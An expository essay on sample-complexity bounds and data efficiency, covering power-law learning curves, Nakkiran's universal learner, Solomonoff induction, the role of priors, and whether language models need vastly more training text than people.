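A measured learning curve is an upper bound on the best achievable error. If a network reaches a certain loss with a billion tokens, the best learner needs at most a billion to reach it, and may need far fewer.

Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on sequences generated by random walks on a graph of about 8,000 nodes, which contains no power laws. The transformers learned to predict the next node with a data exponent of about 0.75. A learner that counts how often each node follows each other node does better, with an excess loss that falls like 1/n, an exponent of 1. The transformers' learning curve was therefore not a lower bound for the task, even though it was a clean power law.

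A limited range can also be misleading, because the power law in Hutter's model becomes an exponential if the number of readings is finite.

Researchers usually infer that an exponent comes from the data when it stays the same across different networks. Hestness and colleagues found the same exponent, to within 1%, for three quite different word model designs. Changing the training algorithm for character models lowered the error by about 5% but moved the exponent only from 0.094 to 0.095. These results rule out many explanations, but all these learners were neural networks trained with gradients, so a cause they share, like the one Liu and Gore propose, would also produce this agreement.

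The evidence would be stronger if the exponent changed as predicted when only the text changed. The two texts that Cagnetta and colleagues used provide some evidence of this, but the exponents predicted for them differ by 0.044, only about one and a half times their combined uncertainty. A better test would use more texts, with more widely spaced values of γ/(2β).

Several findings suggest that the exponent does not depend on the data alone. On the same photographs, it was 0.309 when error was measured on the network's first guess and 0.488 on its first five. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, note that the exponent can also depend on how researchers preprocess the data and on whether the network learns its own features, an effect Bordelon and colleagues found for hard tasks. Pruning the dataset changes the exponent too, if the sample size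 includes only the examples kept.

Turning a measured exponent into a lower bound would require specifying a set of text sources, such as all those with given values of γ and β, and proving that every learner does at least this badly on one of them. Cagnetta and colleagues don't prove this. They assume that a learner can't use a distant token until its correlation with the next token stands out from chance. Sparse parity is a counterexample to the general principle, because 85 records are enough to identify the rule even though no single item is correlated with the label. Cagnetta and colleagues also mention an exception closer to language. On artificial sequences with a hierarchical structure, transformers behave as the theory predicts, but convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, can learn from less data.

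## What the bounds say about claims of optimal sample efficiency

Nobody has proved how much text the best possible learner would need. Even so, people regularly claim that some learner uses data as well as any learner could, or that today's AI systems need a million times more data than they should. What such a claim means depends on the answers to five questions:

- Which class of problems does it cover? A learner that always returns the right rule for one hospital is unbeatable there and useless elsewhere.
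- What does the learner know in advance? If a hospital knows that a patient's average stay is an additive function of 100 measurements, halving the error takes 2.8 times the data instead of 2^51 times.
- What kind of data does it get? Twenty chosen labels can locate a cut-off as precisely as a million random ones.
- How large is the constant? Optimal PAC learners match the lower bound only up to a constant factor, which can make their guarantees useless at any realistic sample size.
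- At which sample sizes does the claim hold? An exponential rate can start so late that nobody ever sees it.

### A learner that eventually matches the others

Nakkiran (2021), in *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws*, described a single learner that does as well as almost any other on every distribution, if n is large enough. The construction adapts a search method that Leonid Levin published in 1973. It uses a list of all possible programs, ordered by length. Given n records and a time limit, such as n² steps, the learner works as follows:

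1. It takes the first log n programs on the list.
2. It runs each of them on 99% of the records, stops any that exceed the time limit, and keeps the predictors that the others return.
3. It measures the error of each predictor on the remaining 1% of the records and returns the one with the lowest error.

If a rival learner is the k-th program on the list, it takes part as soon as log n reaches k. After that, the universal learner can lose to it only by training on 1% fewer records and by sometimes picking the wrong predictor in step 3. The measured error rates are off by about 1/√n, and with only log n of them to compare, the largest deviation isn't much bigger. Nakkiran's bound on the universal learner's expected risk is the lowest expected risk among the first log n programs, trained on 0.99n records, plus

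10√2 · √((log log n + log 2)/n)

At a million records this extra term is 2.6 percentage points. It falls almost like n^-1/2, so if the rival's risk falls like n^-b with b below ½, the extra term eventually becomes negligible. The universal learner then has the same exponent and a constant at most 1% larger. Its running time exceeds the limit only by logarithmic factors. (The restriction to b below ½ comes partly from the proof. Small error rates are easier to measure precisely than large ones, and a sharper bound that uses this fact would cover every b below 1.)

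However, the universal learner needs an enormous sample to reach even short programs. A learner whose program is 100 bits long has about 2^100 programs ahead of it on the list, so log n must reach 2^100, and n must be about 2^(2^100), a number with about 4 × 10^29 digits. With a trillion records, the universal learner tries 40 programs, none longer than about five bits. Nakkiran points out that the list also contains a program with the exact weights of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, but that program is trillions of bits long.

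Nakkiran's result is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems, by which every learner does badly on some distribution. In those theorems, an opponent chooses the distribution after n is fixed. If n is a trillion records, the opponent can look at the 40 programs and pick a distribution on which they all fail. Nakkiran fixes the distribution and the rival learner first and then lets n grow, as in the definition of a universal rate.

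The rivals must also be programs that run within the time limit. Devroye's theorem still applies, so the universal learner's excess error falls arbitrarily slowly on some distributions. But if some program could quickly compute the best rule for such a distribution, a learner that always returns this rule would be on the list, and the excess error would fall almost as fast as n^-1/2. The slow distributions therefore have best rules that no program can compute within the time limit, such as an endless sequence of coin tosses.

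### Averaging over every program

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, drops the time limit and takes a weighted average of the predictions of all programs instead of choosing one. It predicts a sequence one bit at a time, and each program gives a probability for the next bit. A program of K bits starts with a weight of 2^-K, in an encoding that keeps the sum of all weights at or below 1. After each bit, the method multiplies each program's weight by the probability it gave that bit.

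Suppose the true source of the sequence is one of these programs and has length K. The weighted average gives any data at least 2^-K times the probability that the true source gives it, because the true source is one of the terms in the average. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities therefore never exceeds K · ln 2, however long the sequence. Its expected value is the KL divergence between the true source and the average, which is a sum of one part per bit. By Pinsker's inequality, each part is at least twice the squared gap between the predicted and the true probability of the next bit. This gives the bound that Solomonoff published in 1978:

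expected sum over all bits of (predicted − true probability)² ≤ K · ln 2 / 2

For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the squared gaps add up to at most 347 over an infinite sequence. Over the first million bits, the average squared gap is at most 0.00035, so a typical gap is less than two percentage points. The data need not be independent, and the source can change over time as long as a program describes the change.

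The class here contains every source that a program can simulate, but the constant K depends on the source, and nobody can compute it in general. K also depends on the programming language, since a language with a built-in command for hospital data makes programs for hospital sources short and programs for other sources slightly longer. For two general-purpose languages, the difference in K is at most the length of a translator between them, but for a simple source that length can be more than K itself. The method also can't be carried out exactly on any computer, because it would have to run infinitely many programs, some of which never stop.

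The bound agrees with the lower bounds for classification. In the hard case for a class of VC dimension 101, coin tosses decide the labels of 100 rare readings. Most sequences of 100 tosses have no description much shorter than themselves, so K is at least about 100. The total error is then of order 100, so the average over n records is of order 100/n, the same order as d/n.

### Prior knowledge as a smaller class

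A learner's prior is the weight it gives each possibility before seeing any data. In Solomonoff's argument, if the true source has starting weight w, the learner's total error is at most ln(1/w), so a learner that gives the truth a large weight needs very little data. It can't give every possible source a large weight, because the weights add up to at most 1. For example, at most 1,000 sources can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more.

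The sparse parity problem, with ten unknown items out of 1,000, requires at least 78 records. If a chemist tells the hospital that only 50 of the items could matter, about 10^10 rules remain and the minimum drops to 34 records. A learner that uses this advice can succeed with far fewer than 78 records, but the bound of 78 still holds for the original class, because the same learner fails whenever one of the ten items is outside the chemist's list. When a learner is reported to have beaten a sample-complexity bound, it has usually solved a problem from a smaller class, which has its own lower bound.

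If the hospital knows only that the function is additive, the class of possible functions shrinks so much that it can do without almost all the data it would otherwise need. The length of a piece of prior knowledge is therefore a poor guide to how much data it saves.

### General relativity from three video frames

In the short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a civilisation of very clever people who receive a few million bits from another universe and work out its physics. He adds that a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would be seriously considering general relativity after three frames, though not necessarily as its leading hypothesis. The theoretical limit he gives is that each additional bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability.

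By that limit alone, the frames could hold more than enough information. A small colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains 7.4 million bits, while a program for the equations of general relativity might take only a few thousand. But bits help a learner choose between two theories only if the theories give them different probabilities, as in the two-candidate method for lower bounds. Newton's theory and Einstein's predict practically the same pixels for a falling apple, so the three frames barely change the ratio of the two theories' weights from its prior value.

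In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal considered whether a webcam could detect the gravity between two apples. Apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons. In ten seconds, each would move roughly a nanometre (the essay's figure is ten times smaller because of a division error). If a video shows an apple's position to within a millimetre, the evidence per video is about 10^-12, so detecting the attraction would take around a trillion videos. Even this estimate wrongly assumes that other influences average out. A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder than this attraction, and two neighbouring apples may change the flow of air in a way that always draws them together.

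The downward fall is visible, but it has many possible explanations. The ground might exert a constant force, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. The correct explanation requires an invisible body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. To distinguish Einstein's theory from Newton's, astronomers needed centuries of observations of Mercury and a measurement, taken during a solar eclipse, of starlight bent by about a two-thousandth of a degree. The pictures in titotal's essay are computer graphics whose code contains neither theory of gravity, so a learner that deduced general relativity from them would be wrong about its own world.

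Yudkowsky's sentence is trivially true of Solomonoff induction, because every computable theory has some weight before the webcam is switched on. The stronger reading, that the frames would make general relativity prominent, requires a prior that already favours it. One can argue for such a prior on the grounds that the equations are short and elegant, but then almost all the knowledge comes from the prior rather than from the frames of the apple.

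Another critical essay, *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, questions whether any real system could reach even the conclusions that the data support. It compares discovering gravity with the travelling salesman problem, in which a map determines the shortest route but finding it can take impossibly long. It also describes a learner's built-in assumptions as knowledge that must have come from somewhere, which matches the account of priors above. Its conclusion that training an AI system must always be slow is less well supported. The known gaps between what data determine and what fast algorithms can find concern specific problems and rest mostly on unproved assumptions, and nobody has stated "discover gravity" precisely enough to prove that such a gap exists for it.

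### The million-fold gap between people and language models

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that AI has improved mainly through more and better data and has made little progress in learning from less of it. A person who takes in 2,000 words an hour has taken in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, 50,000 to more than a million times as many. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and Patel estimates that self-driving systems have needed at least a thousand times more data than that teenager has taken in over a whole lifetime.

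Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, so size is one possible explanation. Patel puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses and a leading model at roughly 5 trillion parameters. But he argues that under the law fitted by Hoffmann and co-authors, loss = E + A·M^-a + B·n^-b, even unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed by only about a factor of 10.

The calculation is short. Assume that training costs are proportional to M·n. At the best split of a budget, a 1% increase in M lowers the loss exactly as much as a 1% increase in n, so a·A·M^-a = b·B·n^-b. The parameter term is then b/a times the data term. Unlimited parameters remove it, so the data term can grow by a factor of 1 + b/a before the loss is back where it was. The sample can therefore shrink by a factor of

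(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

E, A and B cancel out, so only the exponents matter. The table applies the formula to four sets of exponents. One set comes from Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), who trained models of up to 600 million parameters for *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*.

| Source of the exponents | a | b | Data saved by unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and co-authors | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
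| *Chinchilla Scaling* | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Liu and Gore | 1/3 | 1/3 | 8 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 times |

With the first row's exponents, a model with 20 times as many parameters, or about one per synapse, would need 4.5 times less data. For any b, the reduction stays below a factor of e^(1/a), which is 19 for a = 0.34. A thousandfold reduction would require an a below 0.145, about half the smallest value in the table, so Patel is right that size alone can't explain the gap within this family of curves.

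The factor of 8.5 assumes a starting model trained at the best split. Developers often train small models on much more text than that, because small models cost less to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions ratios of 2,000 tokens per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens, the fit of Barkeshli and colleagues gives a parameter term nearly six times the data term, so unlimited parameters would reduce the tokens needed by a factor of about 180. Both factors come from extrapolating a curve to infinite model size, and Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits can diverge widely at only 300 times the largest measured budget.

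### Other ways of using the same text

The fitted law describes training in which a single network is trained on each text once. Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with unlimited computing but only 200 million tokens, about as many as Patel's adult has heard and read. With standard training settings, repeating the text or enlarging the network eventually made the loss rise, and the best result was about 3.75. With up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, the loss fell steadily as the network grew, towards a fitted limit of 3.43 at infinite size.

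An ensemble that averaged the predictions of three separately trained networks, each with 300 million parameters, already beat the infinite-parameter limit of a single network. Growing both the number of networks and their size gave a fitted limit of 3.17, which the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match. For the best ensemble actually trained, the figure was 3.75 times. So the infinite-parameter limit of a single network does not bound all learners, even those built from the same kind of network.

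Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) took the idea further in *q0*, citing Solomonoff induction as motivation because it also averages over many explanations of the data. They trained a few networks of 1.8 billion parameters for up to 960 passes in total over 100 million tokens, saving a copy every two passes. Each new copy learned partly from the previous copy's predictions. A weighted average of the copies matched a baseline trained on 12.9 times as much text. Kim and colleagues used a different baseline, so the two factors aren't directly comparable. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) considers another use of spare computing power, training a network on artificial data before it sees any text.

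It is unclear whether such savings hold at trillions of tokens. Kim and colleagues fitted data curves with nearly the same exponent, 0.23 to 0.24, to all three recipes, which implies the same saving at every scale. But their largest corpus had 1.6 billion tokens. Qin and colleagues measured how much a repeated or paraphrased token helps compared with a fresh one, and found that the total benefit levels off. By their fit, repeating 12 billion tokens endlessly helps at most as much as having about five times as much fresh text. For a trillion tokens, far beyond their largest corpus of 30 billion, the same formula gives a limit of only about 1.7 times as much.

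All these factors are far smaller than 50,000. Ordinary changes to training have not closed the gap, but no theorem shows that they couldn't. The measured curves are upper bounds on how much text the best learner needs, and people need much less.

### What people know and what they see

People differ from language models on at least two of the five questions, prior knowledge and kind of data. Patel considers whether evolution supplied the prior and answers that the genome is too small to store a trained model. It has about 3 billion base pairs of two bits each, or 750 megabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes. So the genome can't contain the finished weights, but it could still encode a prior that greatly reduces the data people need, because a short assumption can do that. Patel himself suggests that evolution found good settings and objectives for learning.

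Experiments show that people rely heavily on what they already know. In 2018 Dubey and co-authors tested people on a simple video game and on versions that disguised familiar cues such as ladders, keys and monsters. Players finished the original in under two minutes, but needed more than 20 when the main visual cues for objects were hidden at once. Those players still understood space, movement and cause and effect, so the experiment removed only part of their prior knowledge.

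People and language models also learn from different data. The optic nerves carry about 10 million bits a second, or about 2 × 10^15 bits over a childhood of 12 years. That is roughly ten times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text, at four bits per token. Much of the visual data is redundant, and Patel objects that people who are blind or deaf from birth are just as intelligent, so the quantity of sensory data is unlikely to explain the gap. But people also choose much of their data, by asking questions and trying things out, and active learners can need far fewer examples than passive ones.

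The factor of 8.5 is for a fixed next-token loss, while Patel's comparison with people is about skills. Most people would predict the next token of a web page much worse than a language model does, so nobody knows which point on the model's learning curve corresponds to an educated adult.

A fairer test would give a machine the same experience as a person, 18 years of varied input followed by 30 hours of driving lessons. No known algorithm can learn to drive competently from that. Some researchers conclude that a much better learning algorithm is still undiscovered. Others expect that known methods could do it with far more computing, for example by learning a model of the world and practising inside it, or by using networks much larger than a car's computer can hold. Both groups accept that less data is enough, but they disagree about how much computation has to replace it. Sample-complexity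 bounds don't account for computing time, so they can't settle this disagreement.
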